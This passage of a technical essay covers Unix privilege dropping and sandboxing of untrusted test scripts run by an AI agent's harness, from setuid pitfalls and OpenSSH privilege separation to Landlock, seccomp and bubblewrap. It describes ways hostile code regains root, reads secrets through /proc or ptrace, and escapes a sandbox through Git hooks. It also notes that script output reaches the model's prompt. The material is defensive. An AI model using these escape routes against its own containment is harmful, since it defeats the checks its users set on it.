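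The functions did not handle groups. *The Murky Issue of Changing Process Identity*, a 2008 revision by Wagner and two IBM researchers, Tsafrir and da Silva, addressed this. When a set-user-ID program starts, the kernel changes its effective user ID to the owner's but leaves it with the supplementary groups of the person who ran it. The three researchers call this a split personality. Only a process with an effective user ID of 0 can change its supplementary groups, so a set-user-ID program that belongs to an ordinary account cannot drop the caller's groups.

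To find out how common faulty drops were, the three looked for a new one and found it in the first program they examined. Exim, another mail server, dropped its privilege with setgid() and setuid() and checked both calls for errors. In configurations where Exim does not run as root, the calls succeeded on Linux, Solaris and AIX but changed only the effective IDs. An attacker who took over Exim could have restored its privileges and read all the mail on the system. Reading back the saved ID after the calls would have revealed the flaw.

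Dittmer and Tripunitara (2014) disputed part of this criticism in *The UNIX Process Identity Crisis*. They wrote the POSIX rules in a precise notation to check whether each was unambiguous and consistent. The rules for two of the three calls that POSIX then covered passed, under assumptions that Dittmer describes as reasonable in a thesis with the same title. Dittmer and Tripunitara also found problems in the earlier wrapper functions and wrote new ones with stronger guarantees that a change of identity happens completely or not at all.

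The practical complaint about the calls remains valid despite their result. In all three failed drops, setuid() or setgid() did what POSIX specifies for a process without privilege. The programmers had expected the privileged behaviour, a mistake that a precise specification does not prevent.

### Starting a command from a root process

Suppose an administrator installs a launcher that runs as root and starts commands for Alice under the "tester" account, whose user ID is 1001. The launcher's real, effective and saved user IDs start at (0, 0, 0). If it gives up root by calling only seteuid(1001), the test script can take root back.

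| Step | IDs |
|---|---|
| The launcher forks, and the child calls seteuid(1001) | (0, 1001, 0) |
| The child calls exec to start the test script | (0, 1001, 1001) |
| The script calls seteuid(0) | (0, 0, 1001) |

The kernel allows the last call because the real ID is still 0. Until then the mistake is hard to notice, because `whoami`, which prints the name for the effective ID, would print "tester", and the script could not open root's private files.

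The second row depends on what exec does to the saved ID, and the sources disagree. Chen and colleagues write that a process keeps all three IDs across exec unless the new file has the set-user-ID bit, and the 2008 revision repeats this. According to *EXECVE(2)*, the kernel copies the effective ID to the saved ID at every exec, after applying any set-user-ID bit. The POSIX page for the call, The Open Group's *environ, execl, execv, execle, execve, execlp, execvp*, gives the same rule, as does a newer copy of the Linux manual from Arch Linux. The manual's rule is therefore the one to use. According to the version history at the Linux Documentation Project, the manual's present wording dates from July 2006, so the researchers may not have seen it in 2002.

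The launcher's mistake lets the script become root under either rule, because both leave the real ID at 0. The rules differ for a launcher that reaches (1001, 1001, 0) before exec. Under the 2002 description, the script would inherit the saved ID of 0 and could become root. Under the manual's rule, which Linux follows, exec replaces that saved ID, so the script starts at (1001, 1001, 1001) and cannot become root.

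Calling setresuid(1001, 1001, 1001) sets the child's real, effective and saved IDs to 1001, and exec changes nothing because the effective and saved IDs already match. If the script calls seteuid(0), the kernel refuses because 0 matches none of the three IDs and the process has no privilege. No sequence of these calls can restore root, because an unprivileged process can only rearrange the IDs it has. The script could still run a set-user-ID program such as `passwd`, which would run with root's authority to do its own job, as it does for any user.

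### The launch order

A safe launch takes several calls, some of which must run in a fixed order. The first four steps follow Tsafrir and colleagues, and the rest deal with what a new program inherits. All the steps should run in the child, between fork and exec, so that the launcher keeps the authority to start the next command.

1. Set the supplementary groups to those of the new account. The kernel lets only a privileged process do this, so it has to happen while the child is still root. If the child skips it, the script keeps the launcher's groups and can open any file that they can. On FreeBSD at the time of the 2008 revision, changing this list also overwrote the effective group ID, which is a reason to set the list before the group IDs.
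2. Set all three group IDs with setresgid(). This also needs privilege, and the privilege comes from the effective user ID. A group ID of 0 gives a process no power to change groups. A child that changed its user IDs first could be left with root's group in its saved group ID and no means of removing it.
3. Set all three user IDs with setresuid(). From here on, the child can no longer correct mistakes in the first two steps.
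4. Verify the result. The child reads back its user IDs, group IDs and supplementary groups, and then tries seteuid(0), which should fail. If anything is wrong it should stop. Tsafrir and colleagues advise against returning an error and carrying on, because a change that fails halfway leaves a mixture of two identities.
5. Close inherited files, because the launcher's open descriptors would still work in the script. The child normally keeps three, for input, output and error messages.
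6. Clean the environment. The child should give exec a short new list of variables instead of passing on its own, which may contain access tokens and the path of another user's home directory.
7. Call exec.

Steps 5 and 6 could safely come earlier, as long as they come before exec. Environment variables can also change how a program behaves. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe an old attack on `preserve`, a set-user-ID root program. When the text editor vi crashed, `preserve` saved the user's work and then ran `/bin/mail` to notify the user. The attacker set the variable IFS, which sets the characters that separate words in the shell, to a slash. The shell then read `/bin/mail` as the two words "bin" and "mail", and ran a program named "bin" that the attacker had put in the current directory.

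The 2008 code came with two warnings that still apply to launchers. It ignored Linux capabilities, which a process can hold independently of its user IDs, and it was unsafe in multithreaded programs. Threads normally share one identity, so another thread could run partway through the change, with the new groups but the old user ID. A launcher can avoid this by making the change after fork, because the child begins with a single thread.

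### When setuid() fails and nobody checks

In C, code that ignores the result of setuid(1001) looks the same as code that calls a function whose result doesn't need checking. If the call fails, the launcher is still root and runs the untrusted command as root. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, a mistake like this should result in denied access. Instead, it gives the command full access, and because the command usually works, the mistake is easy to miss.

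Programmers used to assume that setuid could not fail for root. From Linux 2.6.0 to 3.0 it could, because the kernel enforced its limit on the number of processes per user during the call. If tester already had as many processes as the limit allowed, setuid(1001) returned an error and changed nothing. A hostile test script could start processes until it reached the limit and leave them running. A launcher that didn't check for the error would then run the next script as root.

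According to *EXECVE(2)*, programs that didn't check whether a call to change their user ID had failed led to security holes so often that the kernel's developers changed the rule in Linux 3.1. The call now succeeds even when the account is over its process limit, and the kernel refuses the later exec instead, so the command does not start. The call can still fail if the kernel cannot allocate memory, or if the requested ID is not valid in the process's user namespace. The Linux man-pages describe failing to check the result as "a grave security error".

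### Alice's agent cannot switch accounts

Alice's harness does not run as root. It and every child it forks have the IDs (1000, 1000, 1000). If a child calls setresuid(1001, 1001, 1001) before it starts the test script, the kernel returns EPERM and leaves all three IDs unchanged, because 1001 is not one of them. The other three calls fail for the same reason. If the harness ignores the error, the script runs as Alice and the tests pass with no sign of the failure.

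The kernel refuses even though Alice wants to give up authority, because user IDs other than root's are not ranked. It has no record that tester is a weak account that exists for Alice's benefit, so it cannot distinguish a request to become 1001 from a request to become her colleague Bob. If it granted such requests, any user could read any other user's files. An unprivileged parent therefore cannot move its child to another account without help from something that has the authority to do so.

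The administrator can provide that help without giving Alice root. One option is a small launcher that tester owns and that has the set-user-ID bit. When Alice's harness runs the launcher, it starts with the IDs (1000, 1001, 1001). Because 1001 is already one of its IDs, the launcher can call setresuid(1001, 1001, 1001) to remove Alice's ID before the script starts. Hostile code in the script then can't call setuid(1000) to get back to her account. Dik described much the same arrangement in 1995 as a way to let a group of users act as a shared account. He wrote that it worked on 4.3BSD but needed a root-owned program on System V Release 4 and 4.4BSD.

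This arrangement leaves the test script with Alice's supplementary groups, because the launcher is not root and cannot change them. The script can still read every file open to one of her groups, such as a colleague's file shared only with "staff". Alice's harness, running at 1000, also cannot send a signal to a process at (1001, 1001, 1001), so it cannot stop the tests itself if they hang.

A launcher with root's authority can set the groups correctly and stop the tests on request, but a mistake in it puts the whole machine at risk. Torek and Dik both thought set-user-ID programs should disappear for reasons like this. They preferred the approach of Plan 9, Bell Laboratories' successor to Unix, in which a separate process with its own authority runs all the time and acts for other users on request. Torek added that Unix could not adopt this approach because the set-user-ID bit and the all-powerful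 root account were too deeply embedded in its history.

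## Splitting one job across several accounts, 1990s to 2010s

The kernel does not let Alice's harness start a command under another account, but a program running as root can start one under any account. Server programs, such as those that deliver mail or accept remote logins, usually start as root when the machine boots. From the 1990s onwards, developers used this ability to run servers, or parts of them, under accounts that belong to no person. The checks that stop Bob from reading Alice's files then also stop one program from interfering with another.

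### Service accounts

A service account is a user account for a single program, and nobody can log in to it. Suppose a machine runs a web server as user 901 and a database as user 902. Root starts both, and each process switches permanently to its own account before it handles any requests. An attacker who takes over the web server gets only user 901's permissions, which don't include access to the database's private files.

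This works only if programs do not share accounts. OpenSSH's remote-login server uses an account called "sshd". According to the notes supplied with the source code, administrators should lock this account and not run other background programs under it.

A service account does not help much when one program needs root for part of its work, so some developers divided the program itself. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) cites several earlier examples, including the mail server Postfix, which runs as a set of cooperating processes. The paper then describes a more thorough division of OpenSSH, called privilege separation.

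### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

A login server needs root to sign a message with the machine's private key, which proves the machine's identity, to check passwords, and to start a shell under the user's account. OpenSSH used to handle each connection in a process that stayed root for the whole session. That process also interpreted data from strangers on the network, so a single programming error could give one of them root access.

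Provos and colleagues divided this process into a monitor, which runs as root, and a child with almost no authority. The child handles all the network traffic and asks the monitor for anything that needs root. A login goes as follows:

1. The main server process accepts a connection and forks. The new process, still root, becomes the monitor.
2. The monitor creates a pair of connected sockets, which two processes can use to exchange messages. It then forks the child, which inherits one end.
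3. The child changes the root of its file system to an empty directory where it cannot create files, so no path it uses leads to a real file. It switches to a user ID and group ID that nothing else uses, and only then starts reading from the network.
4. To prove the machine's identity, the child sends the monitor a hash of the values that the two sides have exchanged. The monitor returns a signature. The private key stays in the monitor.
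5. The child passes on the user's name and password. The monitor checks them and reports whether they are valid.
6. After a successful login, the child hands its state to the monitor and exits. The monitor forks a new child, which switches to the user's account, loads the state and carries on with the session.

Step 6 is roundabout because the first child has given up root and cannot switch to the user's account itself. The child's state includes encryption keys, packet counters and buffered data. The compression state was the hardest to move because the compression library depends on all the data it has already processed. The researchers had to write a memory allocator that kept the compression state in memory shared with the monitor.

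Most requests return only information, such as a signature or a yes-or-no answer. After login, the user also needs a pseudo-terminal, a device that only root could set up. The monitor opens the device and sends the file descriptor to the child over the socket, which gives the child access to that one device, much as Hardy's compiler would have received a capability for one file.

The monitor also tracks how far the login has progressed. At the start, the child may request only parameters for the key exchange and one signature. It may then submit a user name and, after that, try to authenticate. If the child makes any other request, the monitor terminates. An attacker who takes over the child therefore cannot make the monitor sign one message after another.

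### What the separation achieved

The researchers counted about 26,000 lines of code in the separated server, including libraries, and found that 68% of those lines ran without root. For OpenSSH's own code, 75% did. They estimated that two thirds of new errors would no longer give an attacker extra privilege, assuming errors are spread evenly through the code. That assumption is doubtful because the privileged third is largely cryptography and password checking, which may have more or fewer errors than the rest.

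Known flaws are better evidence. The paper describes five, each of which could give an attacker root in the undivided server.

| Flaw | Who could exploit it | What the attacker would get with separation |
|---|---|---|
| Integer overflow in code that processes network packets | Anyone | The unprivileged child |
| Memory error in the zlib compression library | Anyone | The unprivileged child |
| Error in challenge-response authentication | Anyone | The unprivileged child |
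| Off-by-one error in the code for channels within a connection | A logged-in user | The user's own account |
| Error in the passing of Kerberos login tickets | A logged-in user | The user's own account |

The researchers worked this out from where each flaw was in the code. Some of the flaws were unknown when they implemented the separation, so they could not have designed it around those flaws. The zlib error was also outside OpenSSH's own code, so no audit of OpenSSH would have found it.

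In tests on a 1.13 GHz Pentium III laptop, the split slowed the program by less than the measurement error. An uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767, and an uncompressed 10 MB transfer took 1.994 seconds instead of 1.989. The difference was small because the child and the monitor never exchange large amounts of data. The split required changing about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines of code and adding about 3,000.

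Errors in the privileged part remain as dangerous as before. An advisory on Openwall's website (2024) describes a flaw that let an attacker without an account run code as root on many Linux systems, because the flaw was in the server's privileged code. An earlier fix had made that code safe, until someone accidentally removed a line of the fix in version 8.5p1. Separation also cannot help if the password check gives the wrong answer. OpenSSH's *Release Notes* (2026) describe a November fix for a flaw that let attackers bypass password authentication on some Linux systems.

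An attacker who controls the child can also send the monitor malformed requests, and OpenSSH's developers are still strengthening this boundary. Since *release 10.0*, the code that handles authentication has been a separate program with its own address space. *Release 10.4* (2026) added stricter checks on the state that the separated processes pass to each other.

Bernstein, who wrote the mail server qmail, objected to the whole aim, calling the principle of least privilege "fundamentally wrong" in a passage that appears in Schneier on Security's *Thoughts on the Security of qmail*. *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* describes how qmail had stayed secure despite failing to meet his own standards for dividing a program. He accepts that least privilege might reduce the damage from a flaw, but he would rather eliminate flaws and the code that contains them. This is reasonable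 advice for someone who writes a mail server, but it is less useful to Alice, who did not write her test script and cannot rid it of errors or hostile code.

### One user ID for each Android app

Android, Google's phone operating system, runs on the Linux kernel and gives every app its own user ID. Android's *Application Sandbox* describes this as the basis of its isolation. The installer assigns the ID, and each app runs in its own process with a private data directory. A game therefore cannot open the mail app's files, even though the same person uses both. On Alice's laptop, a game and a mail program would both run as user 1000.

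An Android user ID identifies a person as well as an app. Robert, a Stack Exchange contributor, gives the example of the app account `u0_a272`, where "u0" stands for the first person on the device. Its user ID is 10272, which is 272 added to 10000, the start of the range for apps. If a second person uses the same app, Android adds a fixed offset to the ID, so the kernel treats the two copies as different users.

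Apps still need to exchange some data. An app can share it through a "content provider", a component that answers other apps' requests for specific items. Ordinary Unix permissions also let an app open its files to every other app, a practice Android links to data leaks and confused deputy attacks. Android 9 blocked this practice for newer apps with SELinux, a Linux security system whose rules a file's owner cannot override.

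Android's *9.2. UID and Process Isolation* also requires device makers to make an exception and let several apps share one user ID if they are properly signed. The kernel then gives each app the same access to the others' files as to its own.

### Why desktops did not follow

These designs were practical because something with root privileges assigned the user IDs, the programs shared few files, and the programmers knew in advance what access each program would need. None of these conditions holds for the tools on a developer's laptop.

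| Programs | What assigns the user ID | What they share | When someone knows what access they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parts of OpenSSH | The server, which starts as root | Messages and a few open files | When programmers write the server |
| Services | An administrator or a package installer | Usually little | When someone prepares the package |
| Android apps | The system's installer | Data that one app offers to another | When the developer publishes the app |
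| Alice's tools | Nothing, so they inherit hers | The project, settings and credentials | When she runs a command |

File sharing is probably the hardest of these to change. Alice's editor, compiler, version control system and test runner all work on the same project, and she expects changes made by one to be available to the others immediately. If they ran under separate accounts, each of these exchanges would depend on file permissions.

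Agents make it even harder to set permissions in advance. As Christodorescu and colleagues point out, an Android developer can choose an app's permissions before anyone installs it because the app has a fixed purpose, but the permissions an agent needs depend on what the user asks for. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on an issue in a code repository, which requires write access to one comment box, and then to summarize the issue, which requires only read access.

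Even OpenSSH's developers have not divided the client, the program Alice runs to connect to other machines. Miller (2026), in *Call for testing*, writes that there is some desire to divide it so that its network code can be sandboxed, but that this would take a lot of work.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four general-purpose agents, including the widely used OpenClaw. All four enforced limits on file access at the same privilege level at which they processed untrusted input. OpenSSH's monitor was designed to avoid this arrangement.

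### What processes with the same user ID can do to each other

Alice's test script runs as user 1000, and so do her harness, browser and password manager. The table shows what the script can do to those programs on Linux, based on Linux man-pages' *ptrace(2)* and the rules for files and signals described earlier. The last column refers to Yama, an optional part of the kernel that restricts debugging.

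| Action | What the kernel checks | Effect of Yama's default setting |
|---|---|---|
| Open the other process's files | The permission bits, which usually let the owner read and write | None |
| Send it a signal, for instance to stop it | Whether the script's real or effective ID matches the target's real or saved ID | None |
| Read the environment variables it started with | Whether the target's user and group IDs all match the script's, and whether the target allows inspection | None |
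| Attach to it as a debugger, and so read and change its memory | The same | Allowed only for the script's descendants, or if the target has given permission |

The Linux kernel presents information about each process as files in the `/proc` directory. The file `/proc/4321/environ`, for example, contains the environment that process 4321 received when it started. Removing a secret from a subprocess's environment, a common precaution, is therefore not enough to hide it. Suppose Alice exports `GITHUB_TOKEN` in her terminal and then starts the harness, which removes the token from the environment before it runs the tests. The test script does not inherit the token, but it can read it from the harness's file in `/proc`. Deleting the variable from the harness's own environment does not help either, because the file does not reflect later changes, according to Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)*.

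A debugger can also stop a process, read passwords and keys from its memory, and make it run different code. The Linux kernel documentation page *Yama* describes how an attacker who takes over a chat program could use it to attach to the same user's browser, SSH sessions and the program that holds the user's encryption keys. It adds that attackers already hijack SSH sessions this way.

A program can tell the kernel not to let other processes inspect it. ssh-agent, which holds Alice's SSH keys in memory, does this, but many other programs do not. The kernel applies the same protection to a process that has changed its user ID, such as a running `passwd`.

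Yama protects programs that have not taken this step. An administrator can choose between four settings:

- 0 adds no restrictions, so a process can attach to any other with the same user ID that allows inspection.
- 1, the default, limits it to its own descendants and to processes that have named it as their debugger.
- 2 allows only processes with the Linux capability for debugging, which ordinarily means root.
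- 3 forbids attaching altogether, and nobody can change the setting back while the system is running.

Under setting 1, the test script cannot attach to the harness, because the harness is its ancestor. The script can still read the harness's environment, since Yama restricts attaching but not reading. It can also change Alice's files, including `~/.zshrc`.

Yama also has a weakness that affects programs that sandbox themselves in a user namespace, which gives a group of processes its own numbering of user IDs. Alice's processes outside a namespace she created have full capabilities over it, including the one for debugging. At settings 1 and 2, her test script could therefore attach to a program sandboxed this way. The weakness would not help a script inside the namespace attack programs outside it.

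A script running under its own user ID cannot signal or debug other users' processes, read their environment variables, or open files closed to other users, unless it gains privilege some other way. OpenSSH relies on this to protect other programs from its unprivileged child processes. Those processes share one account, so they need something else to protect them from each other. On the systems Provos and colleagues describe, the kernel marks a process that has switched from root to another user ID, and after that only root can signal or debug it.

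### The limits of an account

Suppose an administrator has set up the "tester" account and a launcher, and Alice's tests now run as user 1001. The tests can no longer reach her SSH keys or browser, but several problems remain.

Alice needed an administrator to create the account, and she will need one again to create a second account for another project. On her own laptop she may be the administrator, but entering a password every time an agent starts a new kind of task would be tedious. Letting the agent create accounts itself would give it some of root's authority.

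Accounts are also coarse. Provos and colleagues say the same of Unix privileges in general, because the kernel distinguishes mainly between root and everyone else. File permissions are finer, but they attach to the tester account, not to the task. If Alice tests two projects as tester, hostile code in one can read the other's source code, and each project's tests can do everything in the table above to the other's.

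Changing the user ID does not cut off network access. The researchers could not stop a compromised child process in OpenSSH from connecting to other machines on the local network, some of which might trust the connection because of its source address. Android controls network access by adding permitted apps to an extra group, according to awake-2ts.pages.dev's *App Sandbox*. On an ordinary Linux machine, the administrator would have to add a similar control, such as firewall rules for the account.

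An account usually outlasts the task it was for. If the administrator deletes tester, its files stay on the disk, owned by user ID 1001. A later account given the same ID would own them, so Linux distributions generally leave old service accounts in place and avoid reusing their IDs.

In the 2010s, systemd, the program that starts services on most Linux systems, gained an option that assigns a user ID when a service starts and releases it when the service stops. This removes the permanent account but can confuse people who manage the files. The blog post *systemd Dynamic Users* describes an attempt to assign a stopped database's files to the database's user. The command failed because no such user existed, and the directory's owner appeared only as 65309. The name reappeared when the database restarted.

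Shared projects cause problems even while both accounts exist. Files that the tests create belong to tester, and with the usual permissions Alice can read them but not edit them. If the tests put files in a directory they created, she cannot delete those files either, because deleting a file requires write permission on its directory. The administrator can put Alice and tester in a common group and make the project writable by that group, but any tool that creates files with tighter permissions will bring the problem back. Write access also lets the tests change a build script in the project, which would then run with Alice's authority the next time she built the project.

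## Limits a process can place on its children without changing user, 2000s to 2026

A separate account protects Alice's files from her test script, but an administrator must create it, and the script's output files have the wrong owner. *Practical and Effective Sandboxing for Non-root Users* (Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) addresses how ordinary users could confine a program without root access or changes to the program or the kernel. In one example, similar to Alice's, a user runs a `./configure` script, which prepares downloaded source code for compilation. She does not want it to read the private key in her `.ssh` directory, but it can, because it runs with her full authority.

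Mbox intercepts a script's system calls. A two-line profile hides the user's home directory and allows access to the current directory. When the script writes to a file, Mbox redirects the change to a copy, and the user decides afterwards which changes to keep. Mbox slowed a program that mostly calculates by 0.1%; compressing files, unpacking them and building the Linux kernel by between 12.0% and 20.9%; and a parallel kernel build by 45.2%.

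Mbox limits what the script can do without changing its user ID. Linux, macOS and FreeBSD all have kernel features that work this way.

### Linux capabilities

Linux divides root's power into about forty capabilities, which are not capabilities in Hardy's sense. For example, CAP_SETUID lets a process switch to any user ID, and CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE lets it ignore file permissions.

A root process can give up the capabilities it does not need. An administrator can also attach capabilities to a program file in place of the set-user-ID bit. The network tool `ping` used to run as root because it sends raw packets. With only CAP_NET_RAW, it can still send them, but an attacker who takes it over cannot read other users' files.

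A child process gets a copy of its parent's capabilities at fork, but the kernel recalculates them at exec. If a process with user ID 0 gives up a capability and then starts another program, the new program ordinarily gets it back. To prevent this, the process also has to remove the capability from its bounding set, which limits the capabilities exec can grant.

Dropping capabilities does not restrict Alice's test script, because her processes have none to drop.

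### no_new_privs

The script could still gain privilege by running a set-user-ID program such as sudo, which runs commands as root for users the administrator has approved. Linux 3.5 added a process setting, no_new_privs, that prevents this. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*, any process can turn the setting on, its descendants inherit it, and none of them can turn it off. Once it is on, exec cannot give a process any privilege it did not already have.

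Normally, when Alice runs sudo, its real, effective and saved user IDs are (1000, 0, 0). Under no_new_privs, the kernel ignores the set-user-ID bit, so sudo starts with (1000, 1000, 1000). It cannot become root, even if Alice typed her password recently enough that sudo would not normally ask for it again.

The setting doesn't remove any access the script already has, so the script can still read the SSH key. It can also send requests to more privileged processes. For example, if Alice belongs to the "docker" group, the script can request that the Docker service, which runs as root, start a container with access to the whole disk.

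Linux also requires no_new_privs before an ordinary user can apply certain other restrictions, including system call filters.

### System call filters

Seccomp is a Linux feature that limits which system calls a process and its descendants can make. The process gives the kernel a small program called a filter, which the kernel runs at every system call. The filter receives the call's number and arguments and returns a decision. Korchagin, in *Sandboxing in Linux with zero lines of code*, gives an example that blocks uname, the call that returns the name of the operating system:

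1. The filter checks the processor type, because call numbers differ between processors, and has the kernel kill the process if the type is wrong.
2. It loads the number of the system call.
3. If the number is the one for uname, it returns the error "Operation not permitted".
4. Otherwise, it allows the call.

The filter can choose any error code. When Korchagin changed it, the program reported that uname had failed because the network was down.

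A filter can make a system call appear to succeed without running it. Suppose Alice could install a filter that made setuid() do nothing and report success, and then start a set-user-ID mail program owned by root. The program would call setuid() to drop its privilege, get no error and carry on as root. The kernel therefore accepts filters from unprivileged processes only if they have set no_new_privs, so that no program they start can have more privilege than they do.

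A process cannot remove a system-call filter, only add stricter ones. But filters are a poor way to protect particular files. To open a file, a process passes the kernel the memory address of the file's name, and a filter cannot read the memory at that address. A filter can therefore stop a process from opening any file, but it cannot block access to the SSH key alone.

Another process could read the file name and make the decision, but a second thread in the script might change the name after the check. The same race condition made access() unsafe for set-user-ID programs. Mbox prevents it by copying the name into memory the script cannot write to and pointing the system call at the copy.

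### Landlock

Landlock, which arrived in Linux 5.13 in 2021, lets an unprivileged process restrict access to files by directory. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, describes the procedure, which Alice's harness could carry out in the child process between fork and exec:

1. The child creates a ruleset that lists the kinds of action to control, such as reading files, writing files and making TCP connections. Landlock will deny all of these unless a rule allows them.
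2. It adds rules. For the test script, these might allow reading and running programs under `/usr`, and reading and writing in the project directory.
3. It sets no_new_privs.
4. It applies the ruleset to itself and calls exec.

When the script tries to open Alice's SSH key, the ordinary permission check succeeds because the user IDs match. Landlock then denies access because no rule covers the key. It cannot grant access that the ordinary check denies. Descendant processes inherit the restrictions and can add more, up to 16 layers, but cannot remove any.

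Landlock also prevents a restricted process from debugging or inspecting processes that are not under the same restrictions. The test script therefore cannot read the harness's environment through `/proc`, which it could do in an ordinary session.

The ruleset does not control some file operations, including chmod(), which changes a file's permissions. The script cannot read the SSH key, but it runs as the user who owns the key, so it can make the key readable by other users on the machine. Files that the child opened before applying the ruleset also stay open.

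Landlock's developers have added controls over time, and programs can ask the kernel which version it supports.

| Landlock version | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reading, writing, running, creating and deleting files |
| 4 | TCP connections, by port |
| 6 | Signals to processes outside the restrictions, and sockets with abstract names |
| 9 | Connections to sockets that have a path in the file system |
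| 10 | UDP traffic, by port |
| 12 | Use of Linux capabilities and namespaces |

Before version 9, a script that could not open Alice's SSH key could still connect to ssh-agent's socket and use her keys to log in to her servers. The network rules cover ports but not addresses, so a script allowed to use port 443 can send data to any website.

Salaün, who maintains Landlock, recommends that programs apply whatever restrictions the running kernel supports. On a kernel with Landlock version 3, a program that follows this advice runs without any network restriction. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox for agents' commands that refuses to start on any version older than 6. Salaün's approach makes sense for a program protecting itself against its own bugs, since some protection is better than none. For untrusted code, refusing to start is safer, because the user may be relying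 on a restriction that the kernel does not enforce.

### Seatbelt on macOS

Apple added a sandbox known as Seatbelt to Mac OS X in 2007. A profile lists what a process may or may not do, and any user can start a command under one with `sandbox-exec`. The kernel applies the profile to the command and its descendants, which cannot remove it. They keep the user's ID. A short profile for Alice's test script might be:

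```
(version 1)
(allow default)
(deny network*)
(deny file-read* (subpath "/Users/alice/.ssh"))
```

This blocks the network and the SSH keys but leaves Alice's cloud credentials readable, because the profile allows anything it does not deny. Starting with `(deny default)` fixes that, but then the profile has to list every library and system service the tests use. Apple marked `sandbox-exec` as deprecated years ago but has not removed it.

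### Capsicum on FreeBSD

Capsicum, which FreeBSD included from 2012, comes closest to Hardy's capabilities. A process first opens the files, directories and connections it needs. It then calls cap_enter(), which permanently puts it and all its descendants into "capability mode". From then on it cannot use names that mean the same thing to every process, such as absolute paths and network addresses. It can still use the file descriptors it already holds, and if it holds one for a directory, it can open files inside that directory. A program can also restrict a descriptor, for example to reading only.

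The process keeps the same user ID, but that ID no longer gives it access to all the user's files. In capability mode, Hardy's compiler could not have opened the billing file using a name the user supplied. It would have needed a descriptor, and the user could not have opened the file to get one.

Capsicum's drawback is that most programs expect to use paths. `npm test` looks up an interpreter, libraries, settings and hundreds of source files by name, so it would fail in capability mode without changes. Capsicum suits programmers dividing up their own software, as OpenSSH's developers did. Landlock and Seatbelt suit Alice better because they check each request while letting an unmodified program use its usual paths.

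### User namespaces

A user namespace maps its own user IDs to IDs on the host. Since Linux 3.8, in 2013, an ordinary user has been able to create one. In an example from the Linux manual page *user_namespaces(7)*, a user with ID 1000 creates a namespace and gives it this mapping:

`0 1000 1`

The numbers are the first ID inside the namespace, the first ID outside it, and how many IDs the line covers. ID 0 inside therefore corresponds to ID 1000 outside, and the namespace has no other IDs. If Alice does this, her process appears to be root inside the namespace.

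| What Alice's process does inside | Result |
|---|---|
| Runs `id -u` to print its user ID | It prints 0 |
| Creates a file | The file belongs to user 1000 on the host and appears to belong to 0 inside |
| Opens Alice's SSH key | Allowed, because the kernel compares the outside IDs, and both are 1000 |
| Opens `/etc/shadow`, where current systems keep the encrypted passwords | Denied, because the file belongs to outside ID 0, which has no number inside |
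| Runs `passwd` | The program starts, but the kernel ignores the set-user-ID bit for the same reason |
| Calls setuid(1) | Refused, because the mapping has no ID 1 |
| Sets the system clock | Refused, because the clock belongs to the whole machine |

A user namespace alone therefore does not protect Alice's SSH key. It is useful because it gives her process a full set of Linux capabilities that apply only inside the namespace. The process can use these to create other kinds of namespace, which would otherwise require root.

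The process also keeps Alice's supplementary groups, and she has to disable the call that changes them before she can map her group ID. Otherwise, she could gain access to some files by leaving a group, because a file with the permissions `rwx---rwx` denies its group the access it gives everyone else.

### Mount and network namespaces

A mount namespace gives processes their own arrangement of directories. Alice's process can start with an empty tree, attach only the directories the tests need, and make that tree its root. Her SSH key then has no path, so the test script cannot open it. A new network namespace has only a loopback interface, so its processes can communicate with each other but not with the outside. A process ID namespace hides processes outside it. In the manual's example, a shell in a new process ID namespace is process 1, and listing the processes shows only the shell and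 the listing command.

The program bubblewrap combines these namespaces in one command. Its developers wrote it for Flatpak, a system for distributing desktop applications. Alice could run her tests like this:

```
bwrap --unshare-all --clearenv \
  --setenv PATH /usr/bin --setenv HOME /tmp \
  --ro-bind /usr /usr --symlink usr/bin /bin \
  --symlink usr/lib /lib --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
  --proc /proc --dev /dev --tmpfs /tmp \
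  --bind /home/alice/project /home/alice/project \
  --chdir /home/alice/project npm test
```

bubblewrap then does the following:

1. It creates a user namespace and, with the capabilities this provides, the other namespaces. By default, it maps 1000 to 1000, so the script does not appear to be root.
2. It builds an empty directory tree in memory. It attaches `/usr` as read-only and the project as writable, and adds a fresh `/tmp`.
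3. It makes this tree the root and detaches the old one.
4. It gives up its capabilities, sets no_new_privs, and starts npm with a nearly empty environment.

Real commands tend to be longer. The blog post *Sandboxing AI agents in Linux* gives a command that confines a whole coding agent and attaches 28 files and directories as read-only. The post's author arrived at the list by experiment and suggests recording which files a program tries to open. The command leaves the network open because the agent has to reach its model. It also exposes all of `~/.local`, where some programs store credentials.

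### Alice's test script in the sandbox

The table shows what the test script can reach under Alice's bubblewrap command.

| Resource | Can the script reach it? |
|---|---|
| SSH keys, cloud credentials, other projects | No, because they have no path in the sandbox |
| `~/.zshrc` and `~/.gitconfig` | No, for the same reason |
| Tokens in the terminal's environment | No, because bubblewrap clears the environment and hides the harness's entry in `/proc` |
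| ssh-agent and the Docker service | No, because their sockets have no path in the sandbox |
| The memory of Alice's browser | No, because the script cannot name processes outside |
| The network | No |
| Root's authority through sudo | No, because of no_new_privs |
| Programs and libraries in `/usr` | Read only |
| The project, including its `.env` file | Read and write |
| Processor time, memory and disk space | Yes, without any limit beyond those on Alice's account |
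| The model's prompt | Yes, because the harness adds whatever the script prints |

Write access to the project lets hostile code escape the sandbox. The script could add a Git hook, a program that Git runs when Alice commits. If she commits from an ordinary terminal, the hook runs outside the sandbox with all her authority. Mounting the project's `.git` directory read-only prevents this attack, but a modified build script would have the same effect if she ran it outside the sandbox.

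Tests that download packages need network access. If Alice adds `--share-net`, the script can use the laptop's own network and reach any database that accepts local connections. To limit the script to certain websites, she would need a process outside the sandbox to check each connection.

Unlike the tester account, the sandbox avoids problems with file ownership. Outside the sandbox, the script's user ID is 1000, the same as Alice's, so she owns everything it creates in the project and can edit or delete it. But sharing her ID also makes a configuration mistake more serious. Suppose a test fails because a file is missing, and Alice attaches her whole home directory to the sandbox to fix it. The script can now read her SSH key. Under the tester account, it couldn't, because the key's permissions allow access only to user 1000.

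### Delegated ID ranges

User namespaces can also provide Alice with extra user IDs that are separate on the host. An administrator reserves a range for her once, with a line in the file `/etc/subuid`:

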